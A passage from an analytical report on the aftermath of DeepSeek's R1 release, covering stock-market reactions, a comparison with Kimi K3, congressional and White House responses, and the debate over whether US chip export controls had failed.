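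Their forecast was good news for software companies, but not necessarily for chipmakers. If a new method needs only a tenth of the computing for each answer, people will use more AI, but total demand for computing rises only if they ask for more than ten times as many answers. If they ask for five times as many, chip sales halve despite the growth in AI use. Jevons's paradox therefore depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which nobody could measure in January 2025. Nadella also had a reason to be optimistic in public, because Microsoft was about to report its quarterly results and investors were expected to ask whether it still needed to spend so much on AI.

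Another reply, which did not depend on how users behaved, was that a developer with DeepSeek's methods and more chips could train a better model than DeepSeek could. Amodei had argued that American labs would spend their savings on training better models. Sacks, the president's AI adviser, made a similar point on television. So did Itamar Friedman, the head of the Israeli start-up Qodo, who told Meyer that efficiency gains would eventually run out and developers would then need scale.

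Share prices recovered part of their losses within the week, according to Froman. A year later Siegler, in *DeepSought*, recalled the fear that cheap open models would burst an AI bubble and called the episode "more of a hiccup". Demand for chips did not fall. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Most of that money comes from companies that build data centres, so it is a reasonable guide to their spending on chips, though it leaves out buildings and power.

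Taboga also gives estimates from OpenRouter of how many tokens many companies' models processed in a week. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to these models.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Share of the four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
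| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 110-fold in eighteen months. The four American companies lost most of their market share, but developers used their closed models nearly forty times as much as before. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the shift towards cheaper models was probably larger there than elsewhere.

Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice". The sellers' forecast was wrong, but the figures do not show that lower prices were the reason. Models also became much more capable over the same period, and reasoning models and agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) use many more tokens per task. Companies might have bought as many chips even if R1 had never appeared.

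### The comparison with Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Like R1, K3 came close to the best American models, ranking third on a widely used index of model quality, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights, as DeepSeek had done with R1. K3's price advantage was smaller. R1 had cost about a twenty-seventh as much per token of output as OpenAI's o1, whereas K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also tended to write longer answers, so running the index's full set of tests cost only 29 per cent less with K3 ($2,437) than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($3,443).

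Taboga uses the two releases as case studies to test why investors sold in January 2025. If they sold because a good Chinese model had appeared, the same shares should have fallen in July 2026. If they sold because the model was said to be cheap, different shares should have fallen. The paper's figures below show, for each release, the percentage change in prices from the close on the first day of a short window to the close on the last.

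| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1 |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies were hit hardest. Nvidia lost the most in January 2025, and Zhipu AI and MiniMax did in July 2026. Zhipu AI and MiniMax are Chinese developers that also release open models and have few other businesses. Taboga concludes that investors read R1 as news about how much computing AI requires, and K3 as news that one more supplier could sell a leading model at the going price.

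Taboga, who chose the windows from market commentary, is cautious about what caused the falls and admits that the windows' exact limits are somewhat arbitrary. The returns are not adjusted for other news. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares generally while fighting between the United States and Iran flared up again. Other news could have either added to or offset the effect of a release, so the falls are not an upper limit on what the models caused.

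Taboga's table has no January 2025 share prices for Zhipu AI and MiniMax, so there is no way to tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly as K3 did. The other companies' shares still moved differently in the two events. Meta and Amazon rose in January 2025 while Nvidia fell sharply, but in July 2026 Meta and Alphabet fell further than Nvidia. Two events cannot establish a rule, but these differences are what one would expect if R1's reported cost, more than its quality or origin, caused the fall in chip shares.

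Investors had mostly changed their minds about chips that day, but politicians in Washington responded to the same events by talking mostly about China.

### Trump and his advisers

Trump spoke about DeepSeek that Monday evening at a dinner for Republican members of the House in Florida. Newspapers quoted his remark that R1 "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". The official transcript, Trump (2025), *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, shows that he was at least as pleased as he was worried. He called a cheaper method "a positive" three times in a few sentences, because American companies would use it too and get the same result for less money. He also said that nobody knew whether the reports were true. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he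 said no and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

Trump boasted of revoking Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" just before he mentioned China, and promised to "unleash our tech companies" just afterwards. He therefore used R1 as a further reason for a policy he had already adopted, and announced no new measure in response to it.

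In the same speech, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported chips, most of which come from Taiwan. He made the threat well before he came to AI, in a passage about medicines, steel and his campaign promise to bring factories back to the United States, though *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda*, a bulletin from the law firm Mintz, presents it as his first reaction to DeepSeek. The threat was also hard to reconcile with any plan to outbuild China because, as Trager pointed out, a 100 per cent tariff would make American data centres much more expensive.

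Sacks wrote on X that R1 showed the AI race would be "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* reported. Trump had revoked it a week earlier for other reasons, so Sacks was using R1 to defend a decision it could not have influenced. Sacks added that China would "obviously not" impose similar rules, but Meyer noted that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

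On 28 January, in the interview in which he alleged distillation, Sacks said that American developers had become "complacent" and wasted time on diversity initiatives, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Neither explanation for DeepSeek's success has much to do with Biden's order. Sacks estimated the American lead at three to six months, because R1 was about as good as a model OpenAI had released four months before. He also defended building data centres, since there were "still great advantages to having a lot of chips".

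National security officials were likely to be less pleased than the president. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Meyer that they had yet to give their opinion and would be less positive than people interested in the technology itself. In the following months, the harshest statements did come from people concerned with security, most of them in Congress.

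### Congress agreed on the alarm

Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called the Chinese effort "a serious threat to us and to our economy and our security". A few members were skeptical. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, and John Cornyn, a Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). But hardly anyone in either party argued that the model did not matter. NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found that lawmakers had no shared idea of what to do about it.

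Tighter controls on trade with China had the widest support. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, immediately demanded stronger export controls on the technologies that DeepSeek relied on. Warner wanted to stop China from obtaining the most advanced American models and said he had ideas for changing the chip rules. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) summarises several bills that members had introduced by April 2025. The most sweeping, by Republican Senator Josh Hawley, would ban all imports and exports of AI technology between the two countries and forbid Americans to invest in or lend to certain Chinese companies that work on AI. A bipartisan bill by Cornyn and Representative Andy Barr would allow the government to block some transactions with Chinese companies that involve AI models. Another, by Representative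 Mark Green, would let the president control exports of important technologies to China. All three bills were still in committee that month.

Bans on using DeepSeek on government devices came fastest because agencies could impose them without a new law. Within weeks, federal agencies and congressional offices had told their staff not to use it, and several states later did the same. These bans addressed a narrower problem than the other responses, since they could keep official data from a Chinese company but did not affect which country built the better models.

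Some members of Congress wanted to spend money. Schumer said this "Sputnik moment" was why Congress needed to invest in AI, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who thought the country was already "on the right track", wanted incentives to keep companies building there. Because of R1, some people began to doubt that the largest clusters of chips mattered as much as they had thought, and Friedman advised the government to support universities and smaller companies. Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford, instead expected the technology billionaires to persuade Trump to back ever larger investments.

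Calls for lighter regulation came mainly from Republicans. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden's AI policies, which he said had "impeded" American leadership. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force on AI, instead said companies needed "clarity as soon as possible", which either strict or lenient federal standards could provide.

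These proposals conflicted in places. Cornyn thought it "good news" that DeepSeek had published its model, because American companies could build on it, but Hawley's proposed ban on imports of Chinese AI technology might have prevented that. Cruz condemned Biden's policies in general, which included the export controls that Moolenaar wanted to strengthen. In January, Mintz thought R1 had cast doubt on Trump's hands-off approach, because it helped those in the White House who wanted more rules on what American companies could sell. But Sacks had cited R1 as proof that there had been too many rules.

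The two views are compatible, since a government can restrict sales abroad while leaving developers alone at home. Moolenaar came to hold both. In a June 2025 letter, reported on the House Select Committee on China's website, he argued that "unleashing American innovators" would help to contain the Chinese Communist Party. People who support both policies need only agree that the United States must win, without deciding whether DeepSeek succeeded because of American rules, in spite of them or for unrelated reasons.

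The Diplomat argues that technology companies encouraged this way of talking because it was profitable. Its best example is a full-page newspaper advertisement with the words "America Must Win the AI War", which Scale AI bought on 20 January, Trump's inauguration day and a week before the market fall. The company had received Defense Department contracts worth nearly $250 million. But R1 did change some opinions. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had believed that the United States was two to three years ahead of China, and he now called DeepSeek's rise a "turning point".

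### The House committee's report

Public interest in DeepSeek did not last long. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts about five families of AI models between January 2025 and August 2026. Mentions of DeepSeek reached the highest peak of any family when R1 appeared, then sank to a low level and stayed there. The sample consists of academics, artists and people interested in AI on one social network, so it is not representative of the public. In Congress, the China committee kept working on DeepSeek after the peak.

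On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The House Select Committee on China reached four conclusions in it:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company.
- It covertly changes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
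- It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to copy American models.
- DeepSeek's model appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that US rules now bar from export to China.

The conclusion about data is the best supported, because DeepSeek acknowledges that it sends users' data to China. But it applies only to the company's app and website, since someone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 on an American server sends DeepSeek nothing. The conclusion about distillation rests partly on the "high confidence" of leading American AI companies, which know their own systems best but also compete with DeepSeek.

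DeepSeek did not necessarily break the rules by buying chips that are "currently" restricted. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. It could sell the weaker H20 without a licence until the Trump administration restricted it the day before the report came out, as Gizmodo noted. SemiAnalysis estimated that most of the Nvidia chips available to DeepSeek and its parent fund were of these two types.

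The committee's press release was less careful than the report. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) states that the model "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models", omitting the report's qualifier "highly likely". The release also states that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85 per cent of its responses, whereas the report, as Mintz quotes it, gives a figure of 85 per cent only for responses on topics that the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. That is heavy censorship, but it leaves most ordinary uses of the model unaffected. Moolenaar called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" less than three months after Trump had described it as a good development.

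The committee recommended broader export controls and better enforcement, including more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security and rewards for people who report violations. It also wanted agencies to prepare for "strategic surprise", meaning a sudden Chinese advance in AI. Gizmodo reports that it also suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models. The two leaders wrote to Nvidia the same day, asking for lists of its customers in China and other Asian countries and its correspondence with DeepSeek. In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China said Nvidia's records showed that the company's support had allowed DeepSeek to "dramatically improve R1".

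### The bill against Chinese AI in federal agencies

The suggestion about federal purchases became a bill on 25 June 2025, when Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and one more member from each party introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters sponsored it in the Senate. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explains that a council of federal purchasing officials would publish and update a list of AI systems developed by "foreign adversaries", currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not use listed systems, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday said nobody knew how much Chinese AI the government was using at the time.

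The committee held a hearing on the same day. Moolenaar opened it by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI "at the center". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute" and urged them to maintain and strengthen the chip controls. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, complained of gaps in those controls. Members had already proposed a bill to track chips after sale. Two weeks before the hearing, Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and two colleagues had introduced a bill directing the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025).

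The ban on federal use was one of the few remedies that leading members of both parties could sponsor together. It cost little and imposed no duties on American developers, but it treated every model from a listed country alike, wherever it ran. Taboga argues that a proportionate rule would distinguish a service run from China from published weights on a trusted American computer, although the weights could carry their own risks, which someone would need to test. Congress had still not passed the bill in August 2026.

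### How far the Sputnik comparison holds

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" before trading began in New York on 27 January (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). Schumer and many others repeated the phrase. Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, explained the analogy four days later in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). After the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, the American government feared falling behind and began an expensive crash programme that put men on the Moon twelve years later. Rampell also credits the shock with decades of American dominance in science and engineering. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so it had an interest in a similar national effort.

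The United States was in a stronger technical position in January 2025 than in October 1957, when it had no satellite in orbit. It had the leading AI models, and R1 had roughly caught up with one that OpenAI had first released four months earlier. The Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret, whereas DeepSeek published its weights and described its methods, so American companies could use both immediately.

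The political results differed even more. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. By the end of June 2025, five months after the market fall, Congress had passed none of the bills described here, most of which would impose prohibitions rather than build or fund anything. Mintz had seen no sign in January that Congress would speed up its work on AI, and in April it expected Republicans to wait for the administration's action plan, which Trump had ordered before the markets fell. Stargate, the largest investment of the period, also predated the market fall and used private money. No crash programme followed partly because companies were already spending enormous sums on AI without Congress, whereas in 1957 only governments paid for space rockets.

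## Did DeepSeek show that chip export controls had failed? The debate of early 2025

In Congress, Moolenaar and others took R1 as a reason to tighten the export controls on chips. Many people elsewhere took it as a sign that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had built a model close to OpenAI's best even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Some critics thought the controls had backfired, because a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Defenders answered that effective restrictions had existed for little more than a year and that R1 made them more important. Much of the dispute depends on which chips DeepSeek used and why it could buy them.

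### The flaw in the October 2022 rule

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the interconnect limit as 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions.

Officials expected the rule to set China back by years. They knew it would block Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of the day, and the upcoming H100, according to government sources who spoke to CSIS. They assumed Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits.

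They did not realise that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia builds redundant parts and electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off a defective section and still sell the rest. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the connections without reducing the processing power, and sold the altered chip in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, took only minor re-engineering. The table shows how the two successive rules treated these chips and the later H20.

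| Chip | Processing power | Interconnect speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | over the limit | over the limit | licence required | licence required |
| A800, H800 | over the limit | under the limit | free to sell | licence required |
| H20 | under the limit | no longer counted | not yet on sale | free to sell until April 2025 |

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, says the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. Still, the department did not act until October 2023. Raimondo said the new rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions", as Toh and Tausche (2023) reported for CNN.

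Meanwhile, Chinese companies bought many of these chips. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months to October 2023, although CSIS notes that this includes chips with little use in AI. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven of those months, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. CSIS also cites reporting by *The Information* that the A800 and H800 were so similar to the originals that hardly anyone smuggled the banned versions on a large scale.

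DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, so the first rule did not keep suitable chips from it. The rule failed by the standard of the officials who expected China to fall back on the V100. CSIS, which supports export controls, said the rule had failed and attributed much of DeepSeek's success to the flaw in it.

Other defenders described the purpose of the controls more modestly. Amodei did not think they were designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, thought they were always unlikely to stop one company from reaching a given benchmark score, and that they should deny China a whole "AI computing ecosystem" with enough chips to serve millions or billions of people. These aims may be better than the original one, but they are also easier to defend after R1 than the 2022 expectations that CSIS describes.

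### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

Two days after the market fall, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI because "scarcity fosters innovation". American companies could improve their models by adding more chips, so they felt less pressure to use each chip efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers lacked that option, so they looked for efficient training methods. Once China could make leading chips of its own, which Brookings considered inevitable, it would have both the chips and the methods. Brookings advised the United States to stay ahead through domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation rather than by "tripping up rivals".

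Angela Zhang (2025), a law professor, also wrote that the restrictions had "the opposite effect" of the one Washington wanted. The Diplomat (2025) said the controls had created real bottlenecks, but that without them Chinese companies might simply have copied the American strategy of massive investment.

The usual reply was that AI had been getting more efficient for a long time. Lin and Heim wrote that better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given result roughly every eight months for twelve years. That makes 18 halvings, a reduction by a factor of about 262,000, and most of it came before the controls. CSIS added that American companies had the same financial reason to save computing. DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, already cared intensely about efficiency before 2022, because high-frequency traders make money by being faster than their rivals.

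The trend is good evidence that somebody would have found savings of this size, but not that DeepSeek would have found the same ones at the same time if it had owned H100s. Several experts who favoured controls accepted that the shortage had influenced its research. CSIS called Zhang's claim true "in one sense", since DeepSeek concentrated on methods that suit the H800. Two other RAND researchers, Carter Price and Brien Alkire, said that American policy had pushed Chinese firms to optimise, according to a RAND newsletter. *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view of two CSET staff that limits on computing "likely catalysed" some of the innovations.

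The influence is clearest in the techniques that reduce or hide traffic between chips. Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer of these optimisations.

There is less reason to credit the controls with multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving component that Patel and colleagues considered so important. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese outlet, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had reviewed how attention mechanisms had developed and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Liang did not mention chip bans in this account, although he said elsewhere in the interview that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources.

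Even if the shortage made DeepSeek more efficient, it may still have left the company worse off. Lin and Heim compared training to a chemistry experiment, in which researchers try many mixtures and throw most away. A lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argued that DeepSeek probably needed a lot of computing power to find its efficient methods, and pointed out that it had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, acknowledged some truth in the saying that necessity is the mother of invention, but added that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up over 90 per cent of their computing power.

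Lin and Heim also made a less convincing argument. They wrote that if having less computing power led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, not companies that had spent over $500 million on chips. This shows only that scarcity alone is not enough. Brookings was writing about a company with talented engineers and a good number of chips, though fewer than its American competitors had.

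The H800 also complicated both sides' arguments. Brookings's argument depends on the chip having been a real handicap, because engineers with an adequate substitute for the H100 are under little pressure to economise. Defenders of the controls who said the H800 was practically as good as the H100 could use this against Brookings, but then they could not also cite V3 as proof that the controls were holding DeepSeek back. Amodei was consistent, writing that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American labs and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. CSIS was less consistent, since it described the H800 as close to the state of the art but also reported a claim that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing because of it.

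### Had the controls had time to work?

Heim and Huang said that real restrictions began in October 2023 and that it was too early to say they did not work. Export controls stop new purchases but do not remove the chips a country already has. DeepSeek acquired its A100s before the first rule and its H800s before the second, and both would remain useful for years.

The Foundation for American Innovation expected the effect of the export controls to grow because the 2023 rule fixed the permitted performance, while each new generation of chips is faster than the last. American companies would therefore pull further ahead of what China could legally buy. A new generation takes two to three years to develop and reach users, and Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwell, the successor to the H100's generation, when R1 came out. Heim and Huang described Chinese companies as still running data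 centres with tens of thousands of chips while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands.

Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, thought that if the H800 had been banned earlier, DeepSeek might have had to train R1 on its older A100s, which would have taken longer. Lin and Heim thought it would have needed H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than H100s. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so on that figure DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3. This is a rough estimate, because V3's training used less than a quarter of the H800's theoretical speed and the H20 might have wasted less. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had about 30,000 H20s, though that number may have included chips still on order. If that is right, an earlier ban would have made V3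 harder and more expensive to train, but not obviously impossible.

An obvious weakness of the argument from delay is that it can explain away any Chinese success. It becomes more useful when people commit to a forecast, as Amodei did. He expected the difference in chips between American labs and DeepSeek to "grow greatly" with the next clusters. He also predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China could hide a billion dollars' worth of chip purchases, but probably not a hundred billion. If China could not get the millions of chips it needed, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. If it could, China would have them too, and Amodei feared that it would put more of its effort into military uses.

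His forecast assumes that the government enforces its rules and updates them in time, but its record was poor. Reports of a plan to ban exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, appeared in July 2024, but the ban didn't follow until December. Lin and Heim thought that China had used the interval to stockpile enough memory to last a while. According to IFP, the Chinese company Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the silicon part of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of the controls.

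Defenders treated these as mistakes in carrying out a sound policy. A critic could answer that a policy is not sound if it depends on officials acting faster than they do. CSIS itself wrote that the controls would succeed only if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturing partner, SMIC, from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. It called both tasks "exceedingly difficult" and said controls could at best slow China's efforts.

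### China without the controls

R1 showed that China was not far behind the United States in January 2025. CSIS thought the important question was how much further along China would have been without US chip controls. Before the controls began in October 2022, leading Chinese companies were already ahead of their American rivals in AI patents, published nearly as many highly cited papers and spent nearly as much on data centres. CSIS therefore thought it "entirely possible" that without them China would have overtaken the United States by 2025.

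Comparing China's progress with what it would have achieved without controls is right in principle, since a policy can succeed without stopping its target altogether. But nobody can observe a China without controls. Patents, papers and spending are a weak basis for predicting who would have built the best model, and "entirely possible" is a modest claim.

The Foundation for American Innovation predicted that if the government lifted the controls in 2025, tens of millions of Nvidia's best chips would flow into China, where the army and state companies would hoard them. It expected prices to rise for American buyers and fall for Chinese ones, and China to move ahead soon because it can build power supplies and data centres more easily. The figure of tens of millions is hard to believe, because the largest cluster in the world at the time had 200,000 H100s and Nvidia could not meet existing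 demand.

For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the best American chips. DeepSeek acquired the hardware for V3 and R1 during this period. Its results are therefore better evidence of what a strong Chinese lab can do with good chips than without them, which favours defenders of the controls on this point. However, one lab's results are limited evidence about the whole country, and DeepSeek had unusual talent and funding.

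CSIS also used Nvidia's limited supply to answer the complaint about lost sales. Brookings had argued that broad controls reduced American companies' sales abroad and did little for American leadership. But since 2022 Nvidia had been able to sell every chip TSMC could make for it. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money. Every chip Nvidia did not sell in China went to another customer, usually an American one, so in those years the controls probably cost Nvidia little and gave American labs more computing power.

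This answer works only as long as chips are scarce. If supply caught up with demand, each lost Chinese order would reduce total sales, and the money might go to Huawei. Ball had a related worry, writing that the Diffusion Framework could make Chinese chips more attractive in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates by making American ones hard to obtain there. In January 2025 he considered Chinese chips no match for Nvidia's but thought that could easily change.

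### Chips for users as well as for training

Many people took R1's low training cost as a sign that a country could do well in AI with few chips. Heim and Huang replied that training takes the smaller share of computing. AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing for deployment, or running finished models for users. Reasoning models need even more computing to run. Developers also run their models to produce training examples for the next ones, so a company short of deployment chips may fall behind in research too.

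DeepSeek's troubles seemed to confirm this. When its app became popular in late January, the service suffered widespread outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. Goodrich and CSIS thought a chip shortage was far more likely, though neither had direct evidence. Yasir Atalan, a CSIS data fellow, thought R1 had come "contrary to what export controls promised", but he agreed with the controls' defenders about deployment. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, he expected the cost of running models to prevent Chinese companies from offering their services worldwide.

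The outages are weaker evidence for the controls than they first appear. An app that becomes the most popular in America within days will strain almost any company's servers, and Heim and Huang note that AI companies with more computing power had also suffered disruptions. Soon afterwards OpenAI, which faced no export controls, had to limit the use of GPT-4.5 because it lacked chips. DeepSeek later reopened registration, which CSIS took as a sign that it had bought or rented more capacity.

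The law did not stop DeepSeek from buying chips suited to running its models either. The H20 is slow at training, but it has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running models. Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence, and Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had made more than a million in nine months. If DeepSeek was short of deployment chips in January 2025, high demand and short notice explain this at least as well as American rules. Amodei, Lin and Heim, and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted the government to restrict the H20, which amounts to admitting that the controls did not yet cover deployment properly.

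R1's open weights complicate the argument further, because anyone could run the model on their own hardware. CSIS reports that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose as customers began to use DeepSeek's models. A shortage of chips in China could limit DeepSeek's own service and the use of AI in the Chinese economy, but it could not stop foreigners from using R1 on American chips. Amodei's essay does not discuss this.

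### What Liang Wenfeng said about chips

Nearly every defender of the controls quoted the same remark by DeepSeek's founder. In the July 2024 interview, the reporter asked Liang whether he planned to raise money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he answered; "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

Liang's remark is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek. He was in a position to know, and he was speaking to a Chinese audience six months before R1 made his company a subject of American policy. But he said it before DeepSeek had trained V3 or R1, and he did not say what the company would have done with more chips. He could have been thinking of much larger models that he wanted to build later, so his remark is consistent with DeepSeek having enough chips to train R1.

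Some of those who quoted Liang got a second remark wrong, about why China's best models were behind. In ChinaTalk's translation, he estimated that they needed twice as much computing power because of weaker model structures and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, or "four times more computing power" in all. He was describing a gap in technique, which DeepSeek was trying to close with research, and he did not mention chips in that answer. CSIS, however, writes that, according to Liang, American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results, and attributes this to their use of the H800. Heim and Huang also cite a fourfold disadvantage as part of the gap in computing power between the two countries.

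Other parts of the interview don't clearly support either side. Liang said that "more investments do not equal more innovation", since otherwise the big companies would have monopolised it already. He thought Chinese innovation lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. But he seems to have continued to see chips as the main obstacle. Zhang Yushuo's Yicai article *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (2026) reports similar comments from the minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

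### The dispute over banned chips

If DeepSeek had secretly used large numbers of H100s, Brookings could no longer say that scarcity had produced R1, and defenders of the controls would have to explain how the chips got into China. Alexandr Wang, the source of the claim that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, said the company could not talk about them because they violated the controls, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO*. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work was "fully export control compliant".

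Other versions of the 50,000 figure do not match Wang's. Heim and Huang mention reports of 50,000 H800s. SemiAnalysis estimated 50,000 Hopper chips of mixed types, and ChinaTalk had earlier presented a similar total as Patel's "best guess". People who repeated the figure were probably not confirming it independently. NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from a University of Virginia institute, called the reports "unsubstantiated".

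Even the 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would point to a serious breach of the controls. CSIS found the story plausible but did not endorse it. It had seen no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while the H800 was still available. But its industry sources said that large operations were moving H100s into China by early 2024. *The Information* interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. To fool inspectors, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. Chinese media also reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s, and CSIS noted that the company would have had reason to conceal this.

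None of this connects a particular shipment to DeepSeek. Even proof that the company had used H100s would not have proved smuggling, since Chinese companies could legally rent chips in foreign data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation saw a sign of such remote access in Singapore's 22 per cent share of Nvidia's projected revenue. Figures from CSIS cast doubt on this, because Singapore was the billing address for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year, but only 2 per cent of revenue came from goods shipped there. Most of the chips billed to Singapore were therefore somewhere else, and the figures do not show where. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of smuggling AI chips to China, but by April 2025 nobody had published proof of what DeepSeek owned.

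### The interests of the people arguing

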